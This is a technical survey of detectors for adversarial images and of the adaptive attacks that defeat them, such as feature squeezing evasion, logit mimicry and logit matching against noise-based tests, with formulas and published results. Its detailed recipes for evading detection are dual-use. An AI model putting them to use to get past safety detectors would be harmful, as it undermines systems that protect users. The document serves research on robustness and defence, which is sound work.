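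A threshold this high misses attacks that stop at the decision boundary. If squeezing restores A completely, to (1, 0, 0), the score is $2(1 - p_A)$, where $p_A$ is A's probability in the attacked output. On CIFAR-10, any example in which A keeps a probability above 0.43 will go undetected. The boundary image from the running example, at (0.49, 0.49, 0.02), can score at most 1.02. Feature squeezing did badly in MEAD against attacks that stop near the boundary, which is consistent with this calculation. Xu and colleagues tuned their attacks towards high confidence because they reasoned that a defender could easily reject low-confidence examples. In that case, the defender needs to set a minimum confidence as well as compare predictions.

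### MagNet

MagNet, which Meng and Chen proposed in 2017, alters an image with an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and rebuilds it. The autoencoder is trained on normal images until it reproduces them well, and it tends to rebuild an adversarial image as something closer to a normal one. According to Liu and colleagues, MagNet measures both how badly the autoencoder reconstructs the image and how far the classifier's prediction moves between the original image and the rebuilt one.

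For the second check, MagNet uses the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the output $p$ on the image and the output $q$ on the rebuilt copy. It averages the two distributions and measures the KL divergence of each from that average:

$$\mathrm{JS}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

Unlike KL divergence, the Jensen-Shannon divergence does not depend on the order of the two distributions, and it can't exceed $\ln 2$, about 0.69 nats. In the squeezing example, the average of the two outputs is (0.39, 0.59, 0.02). The KL divergences of the outputs from this average are 0.25 and 0.20, and their mean, the Jensen-Shannon divergence, is 0.23 nats. The L1 distance and the Jensen-Shannon divergence can rank pairs of outputs differently, but both are zero only when the outputs agree, so an attacker can reduce either one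 by making the outputs agree.

### Making the wrong label survive

An attacker who has never heard of the squeezer can still raise $\kappa$. In the simplified linear case, a perturbation of size $r$ gives the wrong class a lead of $g r - m_0$, where $m_0$ is the true class's initial lead. If a share $s$ of the effect survives smoothing, the lead on the smoothed copy is $s g r - m_0$. For the wrong label to survive, the attacker needs

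$$\kappa \ge m_0\,\frac{1-s}{s}$$

With $m_0 = 2.42$, a margin of 2.42 is enough if half of the effect survives smoothing, but the attacker needs 9.68 if only a fifth does. If smoothing removes the whole effect, no margin will help. Saturation of the softmax also helps the attacker. With ten classes, the L1 score is below 0.05 even when smoothing cuts an image's margin from 20 to 6.

Raising $\kappa$ makes the same kind of perturbation larger. An attacker who knows the squeezers can look for a different perturbation, one that smoothing does not remove, by adding a term to the loss. The obvious candidate is the detector's own score above its threshold $\tau$:

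$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c\, f(x') + \lambda \max\big(s(x') - \tau,\, 0\big)$$

This term can obstruct the attack. The two outputs agree at the start, because both favour A, and they come apart as the image crosses the boundary ahead of its smoothed copy. From there, one easy way to make them agree again is to go back to A. Applying the margin loss to every squeezed copy $S_k(x')$ avoids the conflict, since every term then pulls towards the target:

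$$\|\delta\|_2^2 + c \Big( f(x') + \sum_k f\big(S_k(x')\big) \Big)$$

It is easy to work out what margin suffices. If the target has a probability of at least $1 - \eta$ in both outputs, they share at least that much probability, and the L1 distance is at most $2\eta$. Both confidences must therefore reach $1 - \tau/2$. With $K$ classes, the earlier formula for the lowest confidence at a given margin guarantees this when

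$$\kappa \ge \ln\frac{(K-1)(1-\tau/2)}{\tau/2}$$

For the three detectors above, the formula gives these values.

| Dataset | Threshold $\tau$ | Confidence needed in both outputs | Margin that guarantees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 1.1402 | 0.430 | 1.92 |
| ImageNet | 1.2128 | 0.394 | 6.47 |
| MNIST | 0.0029 | 0.9986 | 8.73 |

On CIFAR-10, a margin of 1.92 on the image and on each squeezed copy is enough to evade detection. The clean image in the running example has a larger margin, 2.42. The hard part is reaching 1.92 on the copies with a small perturbation.

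An invented example shows how the added terms help. Suppose the smallest perturbation that fools the classifier alone keeps a fifth of its effect after smoothing. It must be made five times as large to hold the wrong label on the smoothed copy. Another perturbation keeps four fifths of its effect but moves the logits 30% less for its size, so it needs to be only 1.8 times as large as that smallest perturbation. It also leaves the unsmoothed image with a margin of about 0.6, compared with 9.68 for the first. An attacker who relies on $\kappa$ alone may get past the comparison only by producing the abnormally large logits that other detectors look for, while one who uses the added terms can choose a margin in the normal range.

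The optimiser also needs gradients through the squeezers. A median filter passes the gradient to the pixel it selected. Rounding has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so attackers commonly use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), which applies the real rounding when computing the output but treats it as the identity function when computing the gradient. An autoencoder is an ordinary neural network and can be differentiated without this approximation.

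Published attacks have used both routes. In *Bypassing Feature Squeezing by Increasing Adversary Strength*, Sharma and Chen (2018) took the first by strengthening existing attacks, partly by raising $\kappa$. Their attacks got past the joint detector on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with little visible distortion. In *Adversarial Example Defenses*, He, Wei and colleagues (2017) designed adaptive attacks on feature squeezing and two other defences that combine several components. These attacks defeated both the individual components and the combinations with low distortion. Carlini and Wagner (2017) defeated MagNet using slightly larger perturbations. MagNet's designers had claimed security only against attackers who lack its exact parameters, so Carlini and Wagner trained their own autoencoders and relied on the resulting adversarial examples transferring to MagNet.

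Attacks with larger margins succeeded, which is consistent with the finding that Carlini-Wagner examples with 98% confidence were easy to catch. On a ten-class problem, 98% confidence can mean a margin as low as 3.9, and an attacker can make the margin much larger.

### Entropy under a moving mask

Detectors of this type continue to appear. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Learning Models Are Vulnerable, but Adversarial Examples Are Even More Vulnerable*, slide a dark square across the image and run the classifier at each of $n$ positions. If $p_{ij}$ is the probability of class $j$ with the square at position $i$, their signal is the average entropy in bits:

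$$H(x) = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j} p_{ij}\log_2 p_{ij}$$

They flag an image when this average is too high, by default above 0.1. The formula measures only lost confidence, although they present it as a measure of changed labels too. If half of the mask positions gave label A and the other half gave label B, all with full confidence, the average entropy would be zero. In effect, this is a strict minimum-confidence test on masked copies. When two classes share all the probability, an entropy of 0.1 bits corresponds to a confidence of about 98.7%. The clean image in the running example, with a confidence of 0.90, has an entropy of 0.54 bits even before masking.

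Li, Xu and colleagues tested the method on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 classifier that had 96% accuracy. They tried several thresholds against each attack and kept the best result, but a defender who doesn't know the attack couldn't do this. The table shows results for a 7-by-7-pixel square. The false positive rates are calculated from their reported precision and recall, assuming equal numbers of adversarial and normal images.

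| Attack | Caught | Normal images flagged | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSMA | 97% | 5% | 96.0% |
| DeepFool | 95% | 15% | 90.0% |
| Fast sign | 93% | 22% | 85.5% |
| PGD | 75% | 23% | 76.0% |
| APGD (a PGD variant that sets its own step size) | 82% | 32% | 75.0% |
| BIM | 81% | 56% | 62.5% |

DeepFool stops near the decision boundary, where a small mask easily disturbs the prediction. BIM and PGD drive the confidence up, and the entropies of their images under the mask were close to those of normal images. With a 3 by 3 pixel square, detection accuracy ranged from 60.5% for BIM to 96.5% for JSMA. Detection was worse with a less accurate classifier, because such a classifier is also less sure of normal images. With a ResNet-18 that was right 80.8% of the time, detection accuracy against PGD fell to 62%.

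The paper also claims a large improvement by comparing its 76% score against PGD with the 47% that adversarially trained classifiers achieved. These numbers measure different things, because a detector that flagged every image would score 50% on the paper's test, while the 47% is the share of attacked images that a ten-class classifier still labeled correctly.

Li, Xu and colleagues report no adaptive attack. One would be simple to set up because covering part of an image leaves the gradient through the other pixels intact. The attacker could average the margin loss over the positions of the covering square and choose a $\kappa$ that keeps the entropy low. BIM already achieves part of this, although it isn't designed to evade the detector.

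### Logit shifts after filtering

Kim, Kim and Woo (2026), in *Adversarial Deepfake Generation and an Investigation of Purification-Based Adversarial Detection*, studied classifiers that label a picture of a face as real or fake. The attacker wants a fake to pass as real. The signal is the change in the logit for "fake" when a 3 by 3 median filter $T$ smooths the picture:

$$|\Delta| = \big|\,z_{\text{fake}}(T(x)) - z_{\text{fake}}(x)\,\big|$$

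Using logits rather than probabilities made a large difference. In a pilot with one classifier, the filter shifted the logit by an average of 31.06 for adversarial pictures and 0.85 for real ones. When Kim and colleagues computed the shift from saturated probabilities instead, the average for adversarial pictures fell to 0.30, below that for real ones. Comparing logits would therefore expose an attacker who relies on a saturated softmax to avoid detection, as in the example with margins of 20 and 6.

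Kim and colleagues compared six classifiers built on the same pretrained image model, CLIP, but adapted to the task in different ways. The signal was consistently strong in only one, EFFORT, where it separated adversarial from clean pictures with an AUROC of 98% on the team's own attacked fakes, 81% on other AI-generated faces, and 89% on both face swaps and faces with altered expressions. Across the other five, the AUROC ranged from 41% to 91%. They had expected the signal to depend on how little the adaptation changed the original model, but the results did not fit that order, and they have no tested explanation for EFFORT's advantage.

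Ordinary JPEG compression weakens the signal. At quality 80, EFFORT's four AUROCs fell to 79%, 58%, 68% and 72%. At quality 70 or below, no usable signal remained, even when the team combined several filters.

Compression can also cause false alarms. In an earlier attempt, the same team cropped each picture in three ways, recorded how the crops changed the probabilities from eight classifiers, and trained a random forest on the 24 changes. The detector reached an AUROC of 98.1% in the pilot. On the competition's pictures, its false positive rate was 6.7% for lightly compressed images and 87.2% for the most heavily compressed. Cropping changed the probabilities for recompressed photographs much as it did for adversarial ones.

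No one attacked the logit shift itself in these experiments, and Kim and colleagues concede that a picture designed around EFFORT could plausibly evade both the classifier and the signal. When making their own fakes, they simulated JPEG compression at quality 80 inside the attack and took gradients through it so that the perturbation would survive compression. The same procedure should work against the logit shift, with a median filter in place of JPEG or alongside it. The attacker would then optimize for similar logits before and after the filter, not just the same label.

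The 98% figure also calls for some caution, because the team made those fakes with an attack on twelve classifiers, including EFFORT, while the pictures behind the lower figures came from attacks on other models. An ordinary attack on EFFORT may move its logit a long way, which leaves the filter more to undo.

### When consistency adds information

Even if an attacked image of class A and an ordinary image of class B have the same logits, the model's predictions on them may still change differently when the images are altered. Kalita and Singh (2026) show in *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?* that comparing predictions before and after an alteration can improve on the original logits only if, among images with the same logits, right and wrong predictions change differently.

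They apply six mild alterations: a rotation of two degrees, small increases in brightness and contrast, weak random noise, a slight blur, and JPEG compression at quality 75. Their consistency score is the average of two quantities, the share of copies that keep the original label and one minus the mean change in confidence. For a label to change, a rival's logit must gain at least the whole margin $m$ on the predicted class. If $\Delta$ is the vector of changes in the logits, this requires

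$$m \le \sqrt{2}\,\|\Delta\|_2$$

With a margin of 2.42, the logits must move by at least 1.71 in Euclidean distance to change the predicted class. At the boundary image's margin of 0.01, a movement of 0.007 can be enough. Consistency is therefore partly a measure of the margin, and on unaltered test images it added almost no other information. Across 16 classifiers, the consistency score separated correct from incorrect predictions with an AUROC of 81.9%, against 87.6% for plain confidence, and took 8 to 15 times as much computation. Among images with similar margins, the size of the movement had an AUROC of 51.5%, close to chance.

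Attacked images behaved differently. The next table gives AUROCs for telling clean CIFAR-10 images from images attacked with PGD, averaged over 14 classifiers. The attack did not take the detector into account. The second row reverses the detection rule used in the first.

| Signal | Limit 2/255 | Limit 4/255 | Limit 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low confidence | 37.0% | 10.5% | 2.3% |
| High confidence | 63.0% | 89.5% | 97.7% |
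| Consistency score | 82.9% | 80.0% | 72.6% |
| Movement of internal values | 91.4% | 93.6% | 88.8% |

Kalita and Singh find that consistency detects adversarial examples much better than low confidence does. PGD's examples are overconfident, however, so high confidence is a better signal for them, and consistency outperforms it only at the smallest perturbation limit. The case for consistency is stronger against an attacker who chooses a normal margin, because confidence then gives no signal in either direction, but the experiment did not include such an attacker. At every limit, changes in the classifier's internal values under the same six alterations were a better signal than the consistency of its outputs.

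They did run an adaptive attack, on four of the classifiers. It maximises

$$\mathrm{CE}\big(x', y\big) - \lambda\,\frac{1}{6}\sum_{k=1}^{6}\Big[\mathrm{CE}\big(T_k(x'), \hat{y}\big) + \big|\,c(T_k(x')) - c(x')\,\big|\Big]$$

Here CE is the cross-entropy, $y$ the true label, $\hat{y}$ the label the classifier currently gives $x'$, and $c$ its confidence. The first term pushes the image away from its true label. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, rewards copies that agree with the image. The attack used BPDA for the JPEG step.

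| Limit | $\lambda$ | Attacks that changed the label | AUROC, clean against attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4/255 | 0 | 98% | 81% |
| 4/255 | 1 | 70% | 67% |
| 4/255 | 5 | 6% | 9% |
| 8/255 | 0 | 100% | 76% |
| 8/255 | 1 | 86% | 67% |
| 8/255 | 5 | 9% | 5% |

Kalita and Singh interpret this as a trade-off in which an attacker can rarely both fool the classifier and keep its predictions consistent. The loss itself may cause much of this trade-off. Until the label changes, $\hat{y}$ is the true label, so the first term pushes that label's probability down on the image while the second pushes it up on six near-identical copies. The two terms largely cancel at $\lambda = 1$, and at $\lambda = 5$ the second dominates and drives most images deeper into their correct class.

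The AUROCs at $\lambda = 5$ do not show successful evasion either, because they include failed attacks. More than nine in ten attacks failed, and those images kept their correct label and became more stable than clean ones. Among the attacked images at the 4/255 limit, the consistency score still separated misclassified images from the rest with an AUROC of 86%, so the few successful adversarial images were not especially consistent.

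The rows for $\lambda = 1$ are more informative. At the 8/255 limit, the attack still changed 86% of labels and lowered the AUROC from 76% to 67%. A targeted attack with the margin loss on the image and all six copies would probably do better, because its terms would not conflict. Kalita and Singh tested only one objective, with 20 steps. They acknowledge that a stronger attack might break the trade-off, and they do not claim robustness.

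## The noise test of Roth and colleagues and the logit mimicry attack

Kalita and Singh's consistency score uses only the labels and confidences of the altered copies. The full set of logits can provide more information, because an alteration may move the logits in a revealing direction without changing the label. Roth, Kilcher and Hofmann built a detector on this idea in *The Odds are Odd* (2019), using random noise as the alteration. They reported that it caught 99% of attacks on CIFAR-10 with a false positive rate below 1%. By 2020, two groups had independently used logit matching to cut its detection rate to almost zero.

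### How the test works

Suppose the classifier gives an image $x$ the label $y$. For every other class $i$, the detector computes the difference between the two logits, $\Delta_i(x) = z_i(x) - z_y(x)$, which is negative because $y$ has the largest logit. It then adds random noise $\eta$ to the image many times and averages the change in this difference:

$$d_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[\Delta_i(x+\eta) - \Delta_i(x)\big]$$

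A positive value means that the noise has moved class $i$ closer to overtaking the predicted class.

Normal images drift somewhat too. Noise tends to make a classifier less certain, and it probably makes a cat look more like a dog than like a truck. Roth and colleagues therefore measure the mean $\mu_{y,i}$ and standard deviation $\sigma_{y,i}$ of the change on training images for every pair of classes, and use them to put all the drifts on a common scale:

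$$s_i(x) = \frac{d_i(x) - \mu_{y,i}}{\sigma_{y,i}}$$

The detector flags the image if $s_i(x)$ reaches a threshold $\tau_{y,i}$ for any class $i$. With ten classes, this takes 90 thresholds, one for each ordered pair.

In the running example, an attacked image of A has the logits (1.39, 3.81, 0.00) and the label B. Suppose its average logits under noise are (2.20, 3.10, 0.10). A was 2.42 behind B and is now 0.90 behind, a drift of 1.52. C was 3.81 behind and is now 3.00 behind, a drift of 0.81. If normal images of B drift towards A by 0.30 on average and towards C by 0.50, both with a standard deviation of 0.40, the scores are 3.05 for A and 0.78 for C. With thresholds of 2, the detector flags the image because of its drift towards A.

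The same scores can be used to guess the original label, since the class whose score exceeds its threshold by the most is probably the true one. Roth and colleagues improved this guess with a logistic regression for each predicted class. On a wide ResNet, a ResNet image classifier with more channels per layer, the corrected predictions were right for 92.7% of attacked images and 96.0% of clean ones.

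The full detector uses uniform, Gaussian and Bernoulli (two-valued) noise at several strengths. It draws 256 noisy copies for each combination of type and strength, tests the image with each combination and takes a majority vote. Roth and colleagues found that the best combination alone, with fewer copies, performed nearly as well and was about ten times faster.

### Why noise can reveal an attack

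An attacker optimises the perturbation $\delta$ for one particular image. The order in which the perturbation and the noise are added makes no difference:

$$(x + \delta) + \eta = (x + \eta) + \delta$$

Adding noise to an attacked image gives the same result as adding the attacker's perturbation to a noisy version of the original. The attacker didn't optimise the perturbation for that noisy version, so it may work less well there, in which case the logits move back towards the true class.

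Roth and colleagues also describe this drift in terms of the network's last layer. The layer computes each logit as the product of a weight vector $w_i$ and the network's internal values, or features, $\phi(x)$. The change in a logit difference under noise is then

$$\Delta_i(x+\eta) - \Delta_i(x) = (w_i - w_y)\cdot\big(\phi(x+\eta) - \phi(x)\big)$$

An attacker who could set the features directly would turn an A into a B most efficiently by moving them along $w_B - w_A$. A real attacker can change only the pixels, but Roth and colleagues found that attacks still moved the features much further than random noise of about the same size did, and much more in this direction. When they added noise to the attacked image, the features moved partway back.

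Roth and colleagues then mapped the area around attacked images by averaging the probability of the true class over many planes, each containing the attack direction and a random direction perpendicular to it. The misclassified region formed a cone around the attack direction, which they call the adversarial cone, with the true class on either side. A random step from inside the cone tends to lead back towards the true class.

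A standard approximation shows what kind of shape the test responds to. If the classifier is smooth and the noise is weak, with mean zero and standard deviation $\rho$ at each pixel value, the effects of any constant slope cancel out and only the curvature remains:

$$d_i(x) \approx \frac{\rho^2}{2}\sum_j \frac{\partial^2 \Delta_i(x)}{\partial x_j^2}$$

With a linear classifier, noise would cause no average drift for any image, attacked or not. An image inside a narrow cone does show average drift, because the wrong class's lead shrinks in every direction.

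Roth and colleagues checked whether distance from the decision boundary could explain their results instead. Attacked images were slightly further from the nearest boundary than normal ones, with a mean L2 distance of 0.37 compared with 0.27. These attacks used PGD, unlike the minimal attacks that counter-attack detection relies on. Attacked images were also much closer to their originals than to any other image in the dataset. At the 8/255 limit, the distance to the original was about 7.5% of the distance to the nearest other image, so the original class is the one that noise is most likely to restore.

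Noise rarely restores the true class completely. In these experiments, the average probability of the true class rose under noise but never became the highest, so a defender could not simply add noise and use the new label. Measuring the drift lets the defender use a change too small to alter the prediction.

### The reported detection rates

The table shows some of the results against PGD with 20 steps. The perturbation limit was 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 2/255 on ImageNet.

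| Dataset | Network | Normal images flagged | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wide ResNet | 0.2% | 99.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | Seven-layer network | 0.8% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | Four-layer network | 1.4% | 93.8% |
| ImageNet | Inception v3 | 1.9% | 99.6% |
| ImageNet | ResNet-101 | 0.8% | 99.8% |
| ImageNet | VGG16 | 0.3% | 99.9% |

The detection rate stayed nearly constant between 10 and 1,000 PGD steps. On the seven-layer network, the test also detected 91.6% of examples from the L2 Carlini-Wagner attack, though it flagged 4.8% of normal images in that experiment.

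All of these attacks were oblivious. The appendix shows that Roth and colleagues used attacked images to help set the test's thresholds, although they describe the test as independent of the attack. They chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks in a held-out set while keeping false positives within the permitted rate. Many combinations of the 90 thresholds give the same false positive rate, so the attacked images determine which combination the detector uses.

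Roth and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows about the detector. This attacker ran PGD on a loss averaged over 100 noisy copies of the image, using the same noise as the detector, so that the network would still give the wrong label after noise was added. They tried other attacks, including one that took gradients through the test itself, but averaging worked best. On the wide ResNet, the detector still caught 71.4% of these attacks with a false positive rate of 4.5%. It caught 75.5% on the seven-layer network and 81.3% on the four-layer one.

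The paper's results contradict the claim in its introduction that even an attacker who knows about the defence cannot evade the detector. On the wide ResNet, 28.6% of the attacked images passed the detector, and the undefended classifier labelled only 2.8% of all attacked images correctly, so at least a quarter of the attacks fooled both the classifier and the detector.

### Why averaging over noise was not enough

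Tramèr and colleagues found the weakness in this attack by splitting the drift into two parts. Rearranging its definition gives

$$d_i(x) = \underbrace{\big(z_y(x) - z_i(x)\big)}_{\text{lead on the image itself}} - \underbrace{\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z_y(x+\eta) - z_i(x+\eta)\big]}_{\text{average lead under noise}}$$

An attacker's image can therefore fail the test because its lead is too small under noise or too large without noise. The table illustrates this with invented numbers for images that the classifier labels B, where the lead is B's over A.

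| Image | Lead on the image | Average lead under noise | Drift towards A |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary image of B | 2.42 | 2.10 | 0.32 |
| Minimal attack | 0.01 | −1.50 | 1.51 |
| PGD | 15.00 | 6.00 | 9.00 |
| PGD averaged over noise | 15.00 | 13.00 | 2.00 |
| Normal lead, with and without noise | 2.42 | 2.10 | 0.32 |

A minimal attack produces a normal or small lead on the image but loses it under noise. PGD produces such a large lead that even a moderate proportional drop amounts to several logit units. Averaging the attack's loss function over noise makes the lead much more stable. In the fourth row, B loses about 13% of its lead, the same share as in the ordinary image, but the drift is six times as large because B's initial lead is so much larger.

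Tramèr and colleagues acknowledge that averaging improved the attack, but it did not keep the confidence down. They conclude that an attacker facing a randomised defence has to adapt the objective as well as average it over the randomness. The last row shows what a suitable objective should aim for.

### Imitating a class profile

Hosseini and colleagues reached the same conclusion by examining the detector's inputs. The test uses the logits of the image and of its noisy copies, so they designed the logit mimicry attack, which makes both sets of logits look normal for the target class.

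The attacker first collects two profiles for each class $k$ from validation images that the classifier assigns to that class. One is the average logit vector of the images, and the other is the average over noisy copies of them:

$$h_k = \mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,\text{label } k}\big[z(x)\big], \qquad h'_k = \mathbb{E}_{x\,:\,\text{label } k}\,\mathbb{E}_{\eta}\big[z(x+\eta)\big]$$

On CIFAR-10, the profiles amount to 20 vectors of ten numbers each. To turn an image into class $t$, the attacker runs PGD on a weighted sum of the L2 distances to the two profiles:

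$$\alpha\,\big\|z(x') - h_t\big\|_2 + (1-\alpha)\,\big\|z(x'+\eta) - h'_t\big\|_2$$

Hosseini and colleagues set $\alpha$ to 0.25, so the noisy copies get three times as much weight as the image itself. The second term compares the logits of the noisy copies with the profile, which also discourages those logits from scattering widely around it.

The attack has no separate term for fooling the classifier, because matching the profile already does that. Suppose the profile for B is (1.39, 3.81, 0.00). The original image of A has logits (3.81, 1.39, 0.00), which are 3.42 away from the profile. The profile has a margin of 2.42, so by the bound used earlier for label changes, any logit vector less than $2.42/\sqrt{2} \approx 1.71$ away from it also gives the label B. The attack can therefore reach the target class without matching the profile exactly.

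Mimicry gives every logit a target value, whereas an attack that only averages the margin loss over noise does not. If B's logit rises too far above the profile, the loss increases again and the next step lowers the logit. The loss also penalises errors that KL divergence between softmax outputs misses, such as a shift of 10 in every logit or an abnormal logit for a very unlikely class.

The attacker needs gradients from the classifier and has to know what kind of noise the detector uses. The attack doesn't use the detector's thresholds, or its weights if the detector is a neural network, so the same examples can be tried on several logit-based detectors.

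### The three attacks compared

Hosseini and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-56 classifier that was 92.7% accurate. They ran targeted attacks using 50 steps of PGD and a perturbation limit of 8/255, and chose the settings so that every attack fooled the classifier more than 99% of the time. The detectors used 256 noisy copies of each image.

They compared the mimicry attack with two others, both with $\kappa = 50$. One was an ordinary attack with the Carlini-Wagner margin loss. The other added 0.25 times that loss on the image to 0.75 times its average over ten noisy copies.

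They ran all three against Roth and colleagues' statistical test and against their own detector, the small network that takes the image's logits and the average logits of its noisy copies. They trained and validated the detector on 1,000 validation images and versions of those images altered by the ordinary Carlini-Wagner attack, then tested it on 1,000 test images.

The table shows the share of attacked images caught at a false positive rate of 5%, with the share caught at 1% in brackets. The noise strength is the standard deviation of Gaussian noise on a pixel scale from −1 to 1, so a strength of 0.1 is 5% of the pixel range.

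| Detector | Noise strength | Carlini-Wagner | Averaged over noise | Logit mimicry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Statistical test | 0.01 | 55.4% (38.2%) | 51.8% (29.0%) | 0.9% (0.1%) |
| | 0.1 | 99.9% (96.6%) | 48.8% (3.6%) | 2.2% (0.3%) |
| | 1 | 98.4% (96.1%) | 69.2% (58.4%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| | 10 | 98.6% (96.9%) | 88.2% (77.6%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
| Trained detector | 0.01 | 99.4% (97.8%) | 99.6% (99.2%) | 0.0% (0.0%) |
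| | 0.1 | 100% (99.9%) | 93.5% (74.9%) | 1.6% (0.0%) |
| | 1 | 99.7% (99.5%) | 81.6% (69.8%) | 0.2% (0.0%) |
| | 10 | 99.0% (98.1%) | 92.0% (83.9%) | 0.1% (0.0%) |

At a noise strength of 0.1, the statistical test caught 99.9% of the ordinary attacks, 48.8% of those averaged over noise and 2.2% of the mimicry attacks. The trained detector caught 100%, 93.5% and 1.6% of them, respectively. Mimicry was almost completely successful in every row of the table, even though the attack did not use the weights of the detector that Hosseini and colleagues had trained.

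Averaging over noise was more effective against the statistical test than their summary implies. They write that the test still achieves a high true positive rate, but at a strength of 0.1 and a false positive rate of 1%, it caught only 3.6% of the attacks that used this averaging. The trained detector caught 74.9% under the same conditions, so the logits evidently still had abnormalities that the test didn't measure.

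The weakest noise, with a strength of 0.01, changes a typical pixel value by about one brightness level out of 255, so the noisy copies are almost identical to the image. The statistical test caught only about half of the ordinary attacks at this strength, but the trained detector caught 99.4%. The detector probably recognised them mostly from the logits of the image itself, which a $\kappa$ of 50 had pushed to unusual values.

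The results with the strongest noise support the same conclusion. At a strength of 10, about 92% of pixel values end up pure black or pure white. The noisy copies then contain very little of the image, so their average logits should be nearly the same for every input. Of the two leads that make up the drift, the lead under noise becomes roughly constant for each pair of classes, and only the lead on the image itself still varies. The statistical test nevertheless caught 98.6% of the ordinary attacks. An excessive lead can explain this, but an adversarial cone hardly can, because noise this strong goes far beyond any neighbourhood of the image.

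The comparison therefore changes two things at once, because mimicry both imitates all the logits and avoids the surplus margin of the attack averaged over noise. Averaging the margin loss over noise with a $\kappa$ in the normal range might have evaded the statistical test much more often, but Hosseini and colleagues did not report such an attack.

They also measured how predictions changed as they added noise. For Carlini-Wagner examples, the true class was the most likely one over a range of noise strengths. Roth and colleagues had seen the true class gain probability but never come first, and the difference may be due to the attacks and networks used. For mimicry examples, the true class was never the most likely at any strength. These examples no longer had a cone around them and were almost as robust to noise as normal images.

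If mimicry examples looked exactly like normal images, a detector with a false positive rate of 5% would flag about 5% of them. Both detectors flagged fewer, probably because aiming at the class average places the examples in the middle of the normal range, while many normal images lie closer to the thresholds. A detector could learn this regularity, and Hosseini and colleagues then trained one on mimicry examples.

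### Copying the logits of a real image

Tramèr and colleagues developed a very similar attack independently, but used a single real image as the reference instead of a class average. For each class $t$, they chose a normal image $x_t$ and recorded its logits. They then took an image from another class and ran PGD to minimise

$$\big\|z(x') - z(x_t)\big\|_2^2$$

Their tests used Roth and colleagues' own code and a wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255, the setting in which the original paper had claimed a detection rate of 71.4%. They tested the detector with a single source of Gaussian noise and with ten sources combined. The second version needs thousands of noisy copies to classify one image.

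| Attack | Single noise source | Ten noise sources |
|---|---|---|
| Logit matching | 17% caught | 10% caught |
| Logit matching averaged over noise | 0% caught | 0% caught |

Both attacks fooled the classifier every time. The larger set of noise sources made detection slightly worse, which Tramèr and colleagues attribute to the threshold changes needed to keep the false positive rate fixed.

The first row is more informative because that attack was not designed to resist noise. It copied only the logits of an unaltered image, yet the detection rate was less than a quarter of what Roth and colleagues had reported for an attack averaged over 100 noisy copies. Removing the abnormal confidence therefore accounted for most of the drop in detection. Averaging over noise allowed the attack to evade detection in the remaining cases, once the attackers applied it to the matching objective instead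 of the usual PGD loss.

Tramèr and colleagues partly explain why matching the logits of the image also helps against noise. In logistic regression, a linear classifier, confidence and the chance that Gaussian noise will change the label both depend on the distance to the decision boundary. An attacked image with normal confidence is therefore exactly as robust to noise as a normal one. Deep networks are not linear, so an image can have a normal margin and still lie in a narrow cone, which may explain the remaining 17%.

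A real image is a convenient reference because its combination of logits occurs in practice, and the attacker can check in advance that the detector accepts it. A class average may be a combination that no real image produces. If the outputs for a class form two clusters, for example, the average could fall in the gap between them. However, reusing one reference image would give many adversarial examples almost the same logits, which someone monitoring many inputs might notice. The attacker could avoid this by choosing a new reference for each attack.

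Both groups achieved these results with the same limit as Roth and colleagues, 8/255. Like a swapped reference, logit matching avoids the barriers that may have forced Hendrycks and Gimpel's attack to use larger perturbations. However, matching the logits of another class is hard on classifiers trained to resist perturbations.

### A detector with two opposing conditions

If attackers can adjust their lead to pass one test, a defender can add another that this adjustment should make them fail. In *A New Defense Against Adversarial Images*, Yu, Hu and colleagues (2019) proposed a detector with two conditions, expecting that meeting one would make it harder for an attacker to meet the other.

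The first condition is robustness to random noise. The detector adds Gaussian noise to the image, measures the L1 distance between the softmax outputs before and after, and rejects the image if the distance is too large. Feature squeezing uses the same score but applies a filter instead of noise.

The second condition is that the image must be close to a decision boundary. The detector attacks the image with PGD and counts the steps needed to change its label, once for a chosen target class and once for any other class. It rejects the image if either count is too high. Rottmann and colleagues' counter-attack detector does the opposite and flags images whose labels are too easy to change.

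The reasoning relies on two properties of normal images: random noise seldom changes their labels, but an optimised perturbation can change them quickly. Theoretical work suggests that the second property holds because almost every point in such a high-dimensional space lies near a decision boundary. A minimal attack leaves its image vulnerable to random noise. An attacker who corrects this pushes the image deep into the target class, where changing its label takes more steps than it would for a normal image.

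Yu and colleagues first tested the conflict on 1,000 ImageNet images with a ResNet-101 classifier. To avoid excess confidence, the attack aimed for a swapped output, as Malinin and Gales's attack does. A second term minimised the change under noise. After about 100 attack steps, the noise scores of the attacked images began to overlap with those of normal images and then fell below them. At about the same time, the number of steps needed to change the attacked images' labels started to rise. By attack step 400, the middle 40% of attacked images barely overlapped with the middle 40% of normal images in the number of steps needed to change their labels.

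They then designed an attack on the whole detector, with the loss

$$\lambda L_1 + L_2 + L_3 + L_4$$

The first term fools the classifier and the second reduces the change under noise. The third rewards images that would move into a randomly chosen class after a single gradient step towards it, and the fourth rewards images that would leave their predicted class after a single step away from it. The attacks had an L-infinity limit of 0.1 on a pixel scale from 0 to 1, more than three times the usual 8/255, and often produced visible distortion.

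The next table shows how many PGD attacks each condition caught on ImageNet, at a false positive rate of 20%. The learning rate controls the attack's step size. The combined detector splits its allowed false positives among the three checks, so it can catch fewer attacks than the best single check.

| Learning rate | Noise | Steps to a chosen class | Steps to any class | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
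| 0.01 | 58.5% | 20.5% | 0.1% | 49.4% |
| 0.03 | 13.2% | 64.9% | 0.1% | 49.0% |
| 0.1 | 6.6% | 72.4% | 0.2% | 61.2% |

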